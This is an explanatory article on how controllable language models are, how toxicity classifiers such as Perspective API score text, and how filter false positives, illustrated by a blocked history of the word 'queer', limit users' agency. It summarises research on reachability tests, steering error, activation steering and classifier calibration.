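# Controllability of Language Models, Toxicity Scoring and User Agency

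## What are controllability, toxicity scoring and user agency?

The controllability of a language model is the degree to which someone can give its output a chosen property, such as a length of 200 words or a formal tone. Toxicity scoring uses a separate program, called a classifier, to rate how likely a text is to be toxic under the classifier's definition, usually as a number between 0 and 1. Many chatbots combine a model with such a check, so what a person can get from them depends on both what the model can write and what the check lets through. User agency is the person's actual ability to decide what the system writes for them or shows them. It differs from the feeling of control, which a person can get even from a slider that has no effect.

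Suppose a user asks a chatbot about the history of the word "queer". A good answer would roughly follow the account in *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee et al., 2024). The word first meant odd or strange. Reference works trace the sense "homosexual" to 1894 and list it as derogatory by 1914. Late in the twentieth century, activists adopted the word as a name for themselves. Linguists call it reclamation when the people an insult targets adopt it for their own use. The answer has to repeat the word many times and say that it was an insult. The model writes this answer, but a toxicity classifier gives it a high score because of the word, and the user instead receives a line such as "I can't talk about that."

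### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A decoding rule picks one of them, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) points out that nothing in this procedure checks whether the output is useful, correct or harmful.

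If *c* is the text that the model starts from and *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₖ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

p(reply | *c*) = p(*x*₁ | *c*) × p(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × p(*x*ₖ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ₋₁)

To make some replies likelier than others, one can change *c* or change the factors on the right.

A stack of layers computes the factors. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and every layer revises these lists. The lists at a given layer are the model's activations. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is booking a flight and is about to follow "after" with "noon". At layer 8 the choice of the next token is still generic, and by layer 24 it has more or less settled on "noon". Someone with access to the activations can therefore intervene before the model outputs the word.

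What each layer does depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Modern models have between a billion and a trillion of them. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, most of it from the web. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of example answers. After that, they usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a second model trained on people's rankings of answers.

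A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, and a prompt does not change them. An instruction such as "answer briefly" works because it is part of *c* and because fine-tuning has made the model likely to follow instructions.

### From the question to the stock refusal

The deployer, the business that builds a product on a model, usually writes standing instructions that come before anything the user types. For a homework helper, the deployer might tell the model to be polite and keep to school subjects. The user's question about "queer" is added after these instructions, and the model continues the combined text.

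Some systems score the question before the model receives it. The Azure service described in Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, for instance, runs both the prompt and the model's reply through a set of classifiers. If the question passes, the model writes its history of the word, and the finished text goes to the filter, which scores it and determines whether the user sees it. The deployer sets a threshold, and the system blocks or flags any text that scores at or above it. With a threshold of 0.70, the system would show the user an answer that scored 0.69 but replace one that scored 0.74 with the stock refusal.

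Blocking is only one possible response to a high score. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes platforms that add age barriers, attach warnings, temporarily hold posts or send borderline cases to a human moderator. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the scoring service Perspective API, advises against full automation. But these practices come from comment sections and social media, where a post can wait. Chatbot users expect a reply within seconds, which leaves little time for human review.

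Models refuse some requests because of their training, and Ji and colleagues observe that a filter on prompts can have much the same effect. A user who reads "I can't talk about that" cannot easily tell whether the model or a filter produced it, or whether rewording the question might help.

### Where control applies and who holds it

There are five places in this pipeline where someone can change the outcome.

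| Point of control | What changes | When it acts | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | Before release | Developer |
| Prompt | The text that the model continues | In each conversation | Deployer (standing instructions) and user (messages) |
| Decoding | The next-token probabilities, or the rule for picking a token | At each token | Developer or deployer |
| Activations | The numbers that pass between layers | At each token | Developer, or anyone who runs an open model |
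| Filter | Which texts get through | Before or after generation | Filter's developer (classifier) and deployer (threshold) |

Most users control only some of the instructions a model receives, and theirs have low priority. OpenAI gives each instruction an authority level based on whether it comes from the company, the developer of a product or the user, and directs its models to follow the higher level when instructions conflict. If the homework helper's standing instructions rule out any discussion of slurs, the model may refuse to answer the user's question about "queer" before any filter is applied. Microsoft lets its business customers configure the filter's safety policies, including how severe a text must be before the system acts. Those businesses decide whether to give the people who use their products any of that choice.

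Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are the exception. A person who runs one at home is developer, deployer and user at once, and can leave the filter out. Ji and colleagues note that this is why safeguards are unevenly spread across products.

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that language models need controls at run time as well as training, because what counts as acceptable depends on the user, the task and the setting, and no training procedure can list all of these in advance. A trained model does respond to the context in its prompt, but they claim that adjusting weights cannot by itself certify how the model will behave in situations nobody foresaw. Reliable behaviour, they argue, needs something that monitors and corrects the model while it runs, and they propose a feedback controller that acts during generation. A filter is much cruder, since it only lets a text through or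 stops it. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even the most advanced combination of controls could not guarantee that a model would never produce an undesirable output, and three years later Amo Alonso and Pavone still describe the ability to guarantee behaviour as limited.

### False positives and false negatives

A filter makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless text, such as a history of the word "queer", and a false negative when it lets a harmful text through. Hartmann and colleagues call these errors over-moderation and under-moderation when they are systematic. Over-moderation keeps people from speaking or finding information, while under-moderation exposes them to abuse.

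Both kinds of error appear in a 2024 audit of five commercial moderation services by Hartmann and colleagues. One of their test sets, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written statements about minorities, many of them hateful but free of slurs. One sentence, for example, ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. On this set, Perspective API wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On HateXplain, a set of shorter, more explicit texts by human writers, it flagged 42.3% of the harmless texts and missed 20.6% of the hateful ones. A filter's error rate therefore means little without a description of the texts it was tested on.

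The auditors also estimated which words contributed to the mistakes by masking words and measuring how the score changed. "Queer" was among the five groups of words that contributed most to Perspective's false positives on ToxiGen. This makes the blocked history lesson a realistic case. However, false positives were rare on that set, so not every text with the word gets blocked. Chien and colleagues saw similar cases, in which the filter in their study flagged a chatbot's explanation of bisexual erasure and its list of feminist books.

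Newer filters still have this problem. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, report that Perspective API is being phased out and that platforms are turning to language models as moderators. They tested eight such systems on three other reclaimed slurs, with Perspective as a baseline, and found that none of the systems' ratings reliably matched community members' judgments.

Raising the threshold lets more harmless texts through but also more harmful ones, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold could prevent both kinds of error only if the classifier scored every harmful text above every harmless one, and none of the audited services comes close to doing this.

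Another difficulty is that someone has to decide which texts are harmless. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students review 500 sentences from the web, and the students would have kept 91.3% of what three output filters flagged. That figure is not a general false positive rate, because the sample deliberately favoured sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and the students were judging whether to remove text from training data, with the downsides of removal in mind.

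Asking the affected community does not settle the matter either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators about slurs that target their own groups. Agreement within the groups ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The slurs did not include "queer". Hardly anyone would call a plain history of that word abusive, but if a toxicity scorer flags a joke between friends that uses it, readers may disagree about whether the flag is a false positive.

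### Control over the model and control over the filter

*W* is the set of replies that a user can get the model to write, and *P* is the set that the filter passes. The user can obtain only the replies in both sets, *W* ∩ *P*. Control over the model enlarges or otherwise changes *W*, while control over the filter changes *P*. The history of "queer" is in *W*, since the model wrote it, but not in *P*.

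That makes most kinds of model control a poor remedy here, since they adjust the model's output to suit an error in the filter. The user can ask for the same history without the word "queer", and that version may pass, but it will be an odd history that never names its subject. Changing the decoding to make the word improbable has the same result. Activation steering, which alters the model's activations to shift its output, might make the answer's tone drier and lower its score a little, which may or may not be enough to bring it from 0.74 to below the threshold. Retraining the model to avoid anything the filter flags would spread the filter's mistake to every user.

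Controlling the filter addresses the cause but has drawbacks. If the deployer raises the threshold to 0.80, the history appears, but so does every other reply that scores between 0.70 and 0.80, some of which will be real abuse. Exempting the word "queer" from scoring would let through insults that depend on it. The filter's developer could retrain the classifier on more neutral and reclaimed uses of the word, which is a better fix, but it is slow and the user has no control over it. A deployer could also show the reply behind a warning and let the user choose whether to open it, which gives the user some agency without changing the score.

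Sometimes the problem is the model rather than the filter. If training has led the model to decline any question about slurs, the history never enters *W*, and switching the filter off would not help. The user then needs better control over the model. *GenCtrl* (2026), a toolkit for testing generative models, defines a model as controllable over a set of outputs only if every starting point can lead to all of them. A chatbot that can explain "queer" in a new conversation but not after a heated exchange does not meet this definition.

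Deployers have reasons to keep some of this power from users. Chien and colleagues mention psychological distress, legal liability and damage to a platform's reputation. Ji and colleagues add the risks that children may read toxic text and that people may seek a model's help in building a bomb. A threshold that hides a history lesson from one user may also be the only thing protecting another from abuse. In 2024 Chien and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and the University of California San Diego, called for research on how toxicity scoring, model controllability, user agency and language reclamation intersect. The central question is whether users can have more control over these systems without losing the protection that limits provide.

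## How do researchers test whether a language model can be controlled?

The set of replies that a user can get a model to write, *W*, is too large to list, so researchers choose a measurable property, such as length or formality, and test how well someone can set it. They do this in two ways, and a model can pass one test and fail the other. Some researchers feed the model many different inputs and record which values of the property appear. Others ask for a specific change and measure how far the result is from the request.

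### A conversation as a control system

Control theory is the mathematics engineers use to bring a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, to a desired state and hold it there. In 2023, *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto and colleagues) and *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava and colleagues) applied it to language models. According to *GenCtrl*, a paper from Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford, theories of this kind often rely on impractical assumptions. Its method treats the model as a black box and requires only that testers can supply inputs and measure the output on a scale with upper and lower limits.

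The conversation starts from a prompt *x*₀. At each turn, the user sends another message, which serves as the control input *u*, and the model replies with a text *x*. A readout *h* turns the text into a number, *y* = *h*(*x*). For example, *h* can count characters to measure length, while for formality it is a classifier that scores the text between 0 and 1.

The reachable set of a starting prompt contains every value of *y* that some allowed series of inputs can produce by turn *t*:

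R(*x*₀, *t*) = { *y* : some inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₜ₋₁ lead from *x*₀ to *y* at turn *t* }

The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every starting prompt:

C(*t*) = the intersection of R(*x*₀, *t*) over all *x*₀

If a chatbot can write a formal answer after "Good morning" but never after "yo", formal answers are in the reachable set for "Good morning" but not in the controllable set. Because it is hard to check every starting prompt, the team also defines an α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting prompts. With α = 0.1, a value must be reachable from at least 90% of them.

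Neither set depends on whether the model follows the user's request. Request calibration is the agreement between the value a user requests and the value the model produces. If the user requests *u*₀ and the model produces *y*ₜ, one measure of calibration is the mean absolute error, the average of |*u*₀ − *y*ₜ|. A model could be able to reach every level of formality and still be badly calibrated, for instance if it produced slang when asked for formal text and formal text when asked for slang.

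A model builds its text from a finite vocabulary, so it can produce only countably many texts, while a scale from 0 to 1 has uncountably many points. No model can therefore reach most exact scores, so the researchers accept results within a margin γ. With γ = 0.1, they divide the formality scale into 10 bins and test whether the model can produce text that scores in each one.

### How many conversations a test needs

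For one starting prompt, the tester draws *m* inputs at random, runs the conversation with each, and notes which of the *N* bins the results fall in. The test ignores any bin that random inputs would hit with a probability below *p*. The chance that all *m* samples miss a bin above that floor is at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ, and the chance that they miss at least one of *N* such bins is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. To keep that risk below δ, the tester needs

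*m* ≥ max( *N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*) )

The first term is there because it takes at least *N* samples to land in *N* bins.

The tester then repeats the procedure for *k* starting prompts and keeps only the bins that turned up for all of them. A bin that fewer than 1 − α of prompts can reach should drop out along the way, but it may survive by luck, with a probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, turns this into a requirement on *k*:

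*k* ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε is the error the tester will tolerate from wrongly included bins, and δ_C is the risk of exceeding it. If each reachable set has its own risk δ_R, the overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ.

Take the formality scale with its 10 bins and the settings from the team's experiments: *p* = 0.05, α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and an overall confidence of 95%. One way to divide up the permitted 5% risk is δ_C = 0.025 and δ_R = 0.0004. Then

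*k* ≥ log(0.05 × 0.025) / log(0.9) = 63.4, so 64 starting prompts

*m* ≥ log(0.0004 / 10) / log(0.95) = 197.4, so 198 conversations from each

That makes 64 × 198 = 12,672 conversations. The overall confidence is 0.975 × 0.9996⁶⁴, or just over 95%. At five turns each, the model writes up to 63,360 replies, which is manageable for a small model on the tester's own hardware.

The bounds hold for any model because their derivation doesn't depend on how the model works. The team tested the first bound on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, using 10,000 scored replies as a stand-in for the truth. For this test, the formula gave a sample size of 104, but about 40 samples were enough.

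The guarantee applies only to the set of starting prompts, the phrasing of the request and the readout used in the test. It also does not cover outputs that random inputs produce less often than the floor *p*. In the example above, this excludes an output that occurs one time in a thousand, which is a serious gap if the output is harmful. Lowering *p* to 0.001 raises *m* from 198 to 10,122.

The procedure is also stricter than the definition it is meant to estimate. Suppose that 95% of starting prompts can reach a certain formality level and 5% cannot. The level belongs to the α-controllable set, but the tester discards it if any of the 64 sampled prompts fails. The chance that all 64 succeed is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. *GenCtrl* states that the estimate leaves out nothing that belongs in the set, which cannot be right in this case. A finding of full controllability is therefore strong evidence,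 but a finding of partial controllability may be due to only a few failed prompts.

### Formality in three small models

The main language experiment tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model wrote the prompts that opened the conversations. The testers then asked for a story with a formality drawn at random between 0% and 100%. If the classifier's score didn't match the requested formality, the model received an automatic message with both figures, a note that its answer was too formal or too informal, and a request to try again. Each conversation could run for up to five turns. The testers tried the first request both on its own and with five example sentences, at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formality.

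Without examples, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. With examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Five examples without feedback helped the two successful models more than five turns of feedback without examples, while the opposite was true for SmolLM3-3B.

Models that were told both their target and their last score often overshot the target instead of closing in on it. Transcripts from Qwen3-4B, the best performer, suggest why. Asked for 25.65% formality, it first wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", a light variation on the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired". That scored 12.27%. Its second attempt, a complaint about the rain, scored 25.24%. In this successful run, the model largely copied the nearest example and changed a few words.

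When asked for 96.31% formality, the same model first gave an answer that scored 99.72%. After feedback that this was too formal, it gave variations of "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which all scored about 99.6%, and it was still doing so at the fifth turn. These answers count towards controllability because they are within the 0.1 margin of the target, even though the model made almost no use of the corrections.

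Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share of the formality scale kept growing with size, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model still had a mean absolute error of about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for picking a formality at random.

How well a model's formality could be controlled did not predict how well its other properties could be. When the models were asked for a sentence with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters, the controllable share of the range was 61% for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B tended to fall back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Yet it was fully controllable when asked to write an even or an odd number, and Gemma3-4B was not. A claim that a model is controllable therefore means little unless it specifies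 the property, the inputs and the starting prompts.

The experiments did not test toxicity, which appears only in an appendix, as a hypothetical question about whether prompting can bring a model's toxicity score to any value between 0 and 0.4. The appendix says this would take 2,204 samples, but the paper's formula gives 5,073 for the stated settings. The formality results may not carry over to toxicity, since results varied so much even between these simple tasks.

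### What a user gets on asking

The second kind of test starts from the user's request. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025; AAAI 2026), Chang, Schnabel and colleagues had models rewrite existing texts on request. They measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so each text is a point in a four-dimensional space. The original text is **z**₀, the text the user wants is **z***, and the model's output is **ẑ**. The steering error is the straight-line distance between **z*** and **ẑ**.

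That distance mixes two kinds of failure, which the authors separate. Miscalibration is the error along the direction that the user asked for, as a share of the distance requested. Side effects are the error at right angles to it, as a share of the distance that the text actually moved. (The paper's term for this second number is orthogonality.)

For example, suppose a text scores 0.3 for both reading difficulty and formality, and the user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 for both.

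- The steering error is the distance from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.6), which is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32.
- Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, because the text stopped a quarter short of the requested difficulty.
- The side-effect score is 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71, because the text became more formal as fast as it became harder to read.

Measuring only reading difficulty would give a fairly good result here. The side-effect score is the sine of the angle between the movement the user requested and the movement that took place. A score of 0 means the text moved along the requested line, and a score of 1 means it moved at right angles to it.

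Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and screen synopses and set 32 goals for each, with every goal changing three of the four attributes. They spread the goals evenly over the space of possible goals because real chat logs contain many requests for text that is "more formal and longer" but few for text that is more formal and shorter. They measured the attributes only with fixed formulas, because a trained classifier makes mistakes that a tester could easily attribute to the language model. The formality scores in *GenCtrl* come from a trained classifier, so they may have this problem.

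The strongest models in the comparison did better than chance but not well. Median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for choosing the attribute levels at random. Median miscalibration fell with model size, from 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.455 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Some of the remaining miscalibration is probably due to the wording of the requests, since "slightly" and "much" do not name exact amounts. Side effects hardly improved with size. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median side-effect score, 0.718, which means that a typical rewrite moved the text at an angle of about 46 degrees or more to the requested line.

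Attributes that go together in ordinary writing also go together in Llama-3.3-70B's rewrites. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no instruction about formality, the model also made it more formal. Its median steering error was 0.404 when it was asked to move both attributes the same way and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. Someone who wants a more demanding history of the word "queer" in the same relaxed voice is likely to get a more formal one. The difficulty formula uses sentence and word length, while the formality formula uses parts of speech, so the measurements themselves don't force the two scores to rise together.

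Better prompts improved calibration but little else. With detailed instructions, and without the line telling the model to change nothing else, the 8-billion-parameter model's miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed high under every wording. Sampling several answers and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better. With four attempts, the same model's steering error fell to 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with one attempt. The model can write better answers than it usually does, but they are rare, and doubling the number of attempts never lowered the median error by more than 0.031. Picking the best attempt also requires a program that can measure the attributes, which an ordinary chatbot user does not have.

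### Training a model to hit the target

If good rewrites are possible but rare, training might make them common. Chang and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1-8B. They used a simpler task with two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and each request named one of them. The reward increased as the steering error decreased. They also trained versions that were rewarded for reducing only one half of the error. The table gives averages over 1,024 test requests. These averages are not comparable with the medians above, which come from the four-attribute task.

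| Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

In the first row, the model's side effects before training look mild, but its miscalibration is almost exactly 1, the score for returning every text unchanged. It returned the original text in 135 of the 1,024 cases, which avoids side effects but doesn't make the requested change. After training on the full error, the model stopped copying and made much larger edits. Its error in the requested direction fell by about 70%, while its side effects stayed about the same.

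Both partial rewards failed. The miscalibration-only model, which was trained only to move the right distance, disturbed the other attribute more than twice as much as before. The model trained only to avoid side effects almost eliminated them, but its miscalibration became worse than if it had done nothing. A developer who trains a model against one attribute score and never measures the others is in the same position as the developer of the miscalibration-only model.

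The authors also report that training made difficulty and formality more independent, because side effects no longer depended on whether a request went with or against the usual correlation between them. This is weak evidence that the model had learned to separate the two. Side effects barely changed for requests that went against the correlation, from 0.330 to 0.317. The gap closed mainly because side effects rose for requests that went with it, from 0.216 to 0.322.

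### More specific requests

Requests also differ in how precisely they specify the wording. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark that states each aim at three levels of specificity. If the aim is to make a text more redundant, the broad version asks for redundancy in general, the middle version asks the model to restate each point immediately in other words, and the narrow version requires the characters "(i.e.,". Other aims concern sentiment and personality, such as an enthusiastic tone, which at the narrow level means using the word "hooray". Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it met the aim, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, which drops sharply if any one of them is low.

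According to the paper's abstract, control often degrades as aims become more specific, and this is true of activation steering. On Gemma-2-9B, the best steering method fell from a score of about 3 at the broad level to below 2 at the narrow one, and on the other two models, from the Qwen and Llama families, it fell to about 1. Two simpler methods dropped almost to 0. Stronger steering did not solve the problem, because beyond a certain point the answers became less fluent and ignored the user's question. Plain prompting, however, scored around 3 at all three levels. The clearest exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which often left out the small verbal markers when prompted without examples, but three examples corrected this.

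*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap with a stricter check. It used format rules that a program can verify, such as writing in lowercase, using one sentence or avoiding commas. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters obeyed 90% to 96% of the rules when the prompt stated them. Without the instruction in the prompt, the best steering methods achieved 28% to 39%. None of them ever produced the required closing sentence "Hope this helps!". Steering in a general direction can make lowercase more likely at every token, but an exact sentence requires specific words in a specific order and place.

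Researchers also test whether controlling a model damages its abilities. When Cai and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards shorter reasoning on mathematics problems, the steering method that shortened it most cut its length by 23% and reduced the share of correct answers from 51% to 34%. Instructing the model to be brief cut the length by 30%, with 47% of answers correct. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a broader set of tests for such damage, with separate measures of language quality, general ability, and safety and reliability.

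This is fairly good news for chatbot users, because the prompt is the control they have. At least in models of this size, prompting works well for getting a particular word or format into a text, but much less well for changing one quality of the text by a given amount without changing the others.

### Possible outputs and delivered outputs

Chang and colleagues assume that every goal they set is feasible, whereas *GenCtrl* is designed to test whether a goal is feasible. If some goals are not feasible, part of the steering error comes from requests that no prompt could have satisfied. However, users who know which outputs are reachable still know little about what they will get when they ask for one.

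*GenCtrl* reports cases in which models did well on one test of control and badly on another. In the task with even and odd numbers, SmolLM3-3B usually gave the kind of number the user wanted, but it was not controllable, because it could not produce one of the two kinds from some starting prompts. Its average accuracy concealed this. Two image generators had the opposite problem. They could produce the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A user of such a system could eventually get any level of saturation, but only by trying again until it appeared, which gives the user little agency.

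Testing reachability for several attributes at once can take many conversations. Four attributes with 10 bins each make up to 10,000 combinations. If all of them occur, their average share is 1 in 10,000, so the floor *p* has to fall to about that level. At the earlier confidence level, this takes some 170,000 conversations per starting prompt, though the number may be lower in practice because attributes that move together leave many combinations empty. The steering error avoids this problem because it is an average over sampled requests, but for the same reason it gives no assurance about any particular request. A team that wants a bound on one attribute would therefore choose the reachability test, while the steering error is better suited to measuring how a writing tool treats its users.

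All these figures come from small models or from models available by mid-2025. The 2026 benchmarks used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 is among the newest models that Chang and colleagues tested. The exact error rates are therefore a poor guide to the leading models at the end of 2026, but the trends are more useful. In both lines of work, larger models came closer to the requested amount, though the gains in calibration on formality levelled off early. Side effects barely changed with model size, so this problem seems the least likely to have gone away by itself.

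### Feedback while the model writes

The feedback controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone propose is part of a framework they call Controllable AI. (Amo Alonso also co-wrote *GenCtrl*.) They describe a language model as a set of nested loops, where each loop has to finish before the one outside it can take a step. Someone could in principle measure and correct the system in any of these loops, whether between layers, between tokens or between messages.

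Part of the case for controlling a model during generation rests on how models learn. In the first stages of training, a model predicts each token from correct preceding text. In use, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. It has had little practice at recovering from them, so small errors early in a reply can grow. A similar problem occurs in engineering when a mathematical model is fitted to a machine running without feedback, because the fit can be very poor once feedback is added. Later training with rewards does use the language model's own text, but it scores the reply as a whole and supplies no target for each step. A controller that acts during generation could catch an error before the rest of the reply builds on it.

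Engineers in the mid-twentieth century could not fully describe a jet engine or a chemical reactor in equations, but they made these machines dependable by measuring a few important quantities and continuously correcting them. Partly because of this history, Amo Alonso and Pavone think the same approach can work for models that nobody fully understands. In its simplest form, the controller changes the activations *h* at some layer to *h* + *u*(*h*), where the correction *u* depends on the current *h*.

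That dependence sets the proposal apart from most of the steering in the benchmarks above, which adds a fixed push whatever the model is doing. The poor results for fixed pushes are therefore not evidence for or against feedback. The formality experiment comes closer to testing it and gives some reason for caution, since models that received precise feedback after every reply still overshot. But that feedback was a templated message, and its effect depended on how the model interpreted it. The experiment examined which values are reachable, and the team left the design of a good controller to later work.

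Any such controller also needs to measure accurately the quantity it corrects. Length is easy to count at every step, but the obvious tool for measuring toxicity is the kind of classifier that mistakes a history of the word "queer" for abuse. A controller that relied on it would steer the model away from that history as it wrote.

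## What does a toxicity score measure?

The filter in the earlier example blocked a history of the word "queer" because the text scored 0.74. Whether such a score justifies blocking a text depends on how the classifier calculates it. The best-documented classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 and has always offered for free. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that Perspective processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. The service closes on 31 December 2026, but much of what researchers know about toxic output from language models is based on its scores.

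### From raters' answers to a number

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Toxicity is one of six attributes that the service scores in regular use, along with severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how Jigsaw built the main model. Crowd workers rated comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment, without seeing the conversation it came from. According to later Jigsaw documentation, reproduced by the software project ModsysML, 3 to 10 people rate each comment, and its label is the fraction who call it toxic. If 6 out of 10 raters do,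 the label is 0.6. Jigsaw then trained a neural network to predict such labels from the text alone.

The score is therefore an estimate of how likely a reader is to call the text toxic. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted in a GitHub discussion, gives the example of "You are an idiot", which might score 0.8 because 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. The score doesn't measure how bad they would find it. "I know which school your daughter goes to" can be far more frightening, but it contains no rude words and might well score lower. The severe toxicity attribute doesn't solve this, because it is also a probability. A text that scores 0.9 on it is more likely to be very toxic than one that scores 0.6, but it may not be any worse.

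To act on a toxicity score, people have to pick a threshold, and they pick very different ones. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for comment sections, rejects comments that score above 0.8 unless the site changes the setting. Jigsaw suggests that a site with few moderators might hold comments for review only if they score 0.9 or more. It recommends that social scientists try 0.7 or 0.9, and that researchers who filter training data use at least 0.9, since lower thresholds increase the potential for bias. RealToxicityPrompts, a popular benchmark made from about 100,000 sentences from the web, uses 0.5. The history of "queer" scored 0.74, so it would count as toxic in the benchmark, but the add-on would accept it by default.

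### Why a score of 0.7 does not mean 70%

Score calibration is how closely a classifier's scores match some real quantity. If Perspective's scores were calibrated to readers' judgments, about 70% of the texts that score 0.7 would strike most readers as toxic.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested this on tweets sent to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. Five trained annotators used Jigsaw's definition to label 1,000 tweets, 50 from each 0.05-wide score band. A majority of the annotators judged only about 20% of the tweets scoring around 0.7 to be toxic.

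Perspective ranked tweets by toxicity much better than it estimated the probability that each one was toxic. Given a random toxic tweet and a random harmless one, it scored the toxic one higher about 90% of the time. Vidgen and colleagues could therefore correct the scores by fitting a curve that converts each score into the observed probability of toxicity. On tweets not used to fit the curve, this cut the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.06 without changing the order of the tweets. A deployer could do the same for its own product with around 1,000 labelled texts.

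Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how Jigsaw scaled the scores. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it normalised them on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that the scores are perfectly calibrated on that dataset, so that 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a text is toxic. On a site where only one text in ten is toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, which gives

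odds = (7/3) × (1/9) = 7/27, or a probability of 7/34 ≈ 21%

Where one text in a hundred is toxic, the same calculation gives 7/304, or about 2%. The first result is close to what Vidgen and colleagues observed, but this may be a coincidence, since they don't report how common toxicity was among all the tweets. The calculation also assumes that toxic texts look much the same on every site, and that harmless texts do too. But it shows why no single correction can work for every site.

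Poor calibration also affects research that counts toxic texts. For one candidate, Ivan Lewis, the number of toxic tweets received during the campaign was two at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7. The apparent timing of the abuse also changed considerably. The choice of method mattered much less for Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets.

### What 241 papers relied on

Of the papers in the 2026 review, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. The review concludes that Perspective was never fit for the central role it came to play.

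One of the review's objections is that Jigsaw's raters were given a broader definition of toxicity than the public one. The public definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away. The raters' instructions joined these conditions with "or", asking for a comment that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". The raters could therefore call a rude remark toxic even if nobody would leave over it, and the model was trained on their answers. The review also questions whether toxicity drives people away at all, citing a 2025 experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. However, people who keep reading a quarrel may not be willing to join it, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about who leaves a discussion.

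Researchers also stretched the score to cover related ideas, such as hate speech and political incivility. When one team compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets from the US Congress, no threshold produced an F1 above 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

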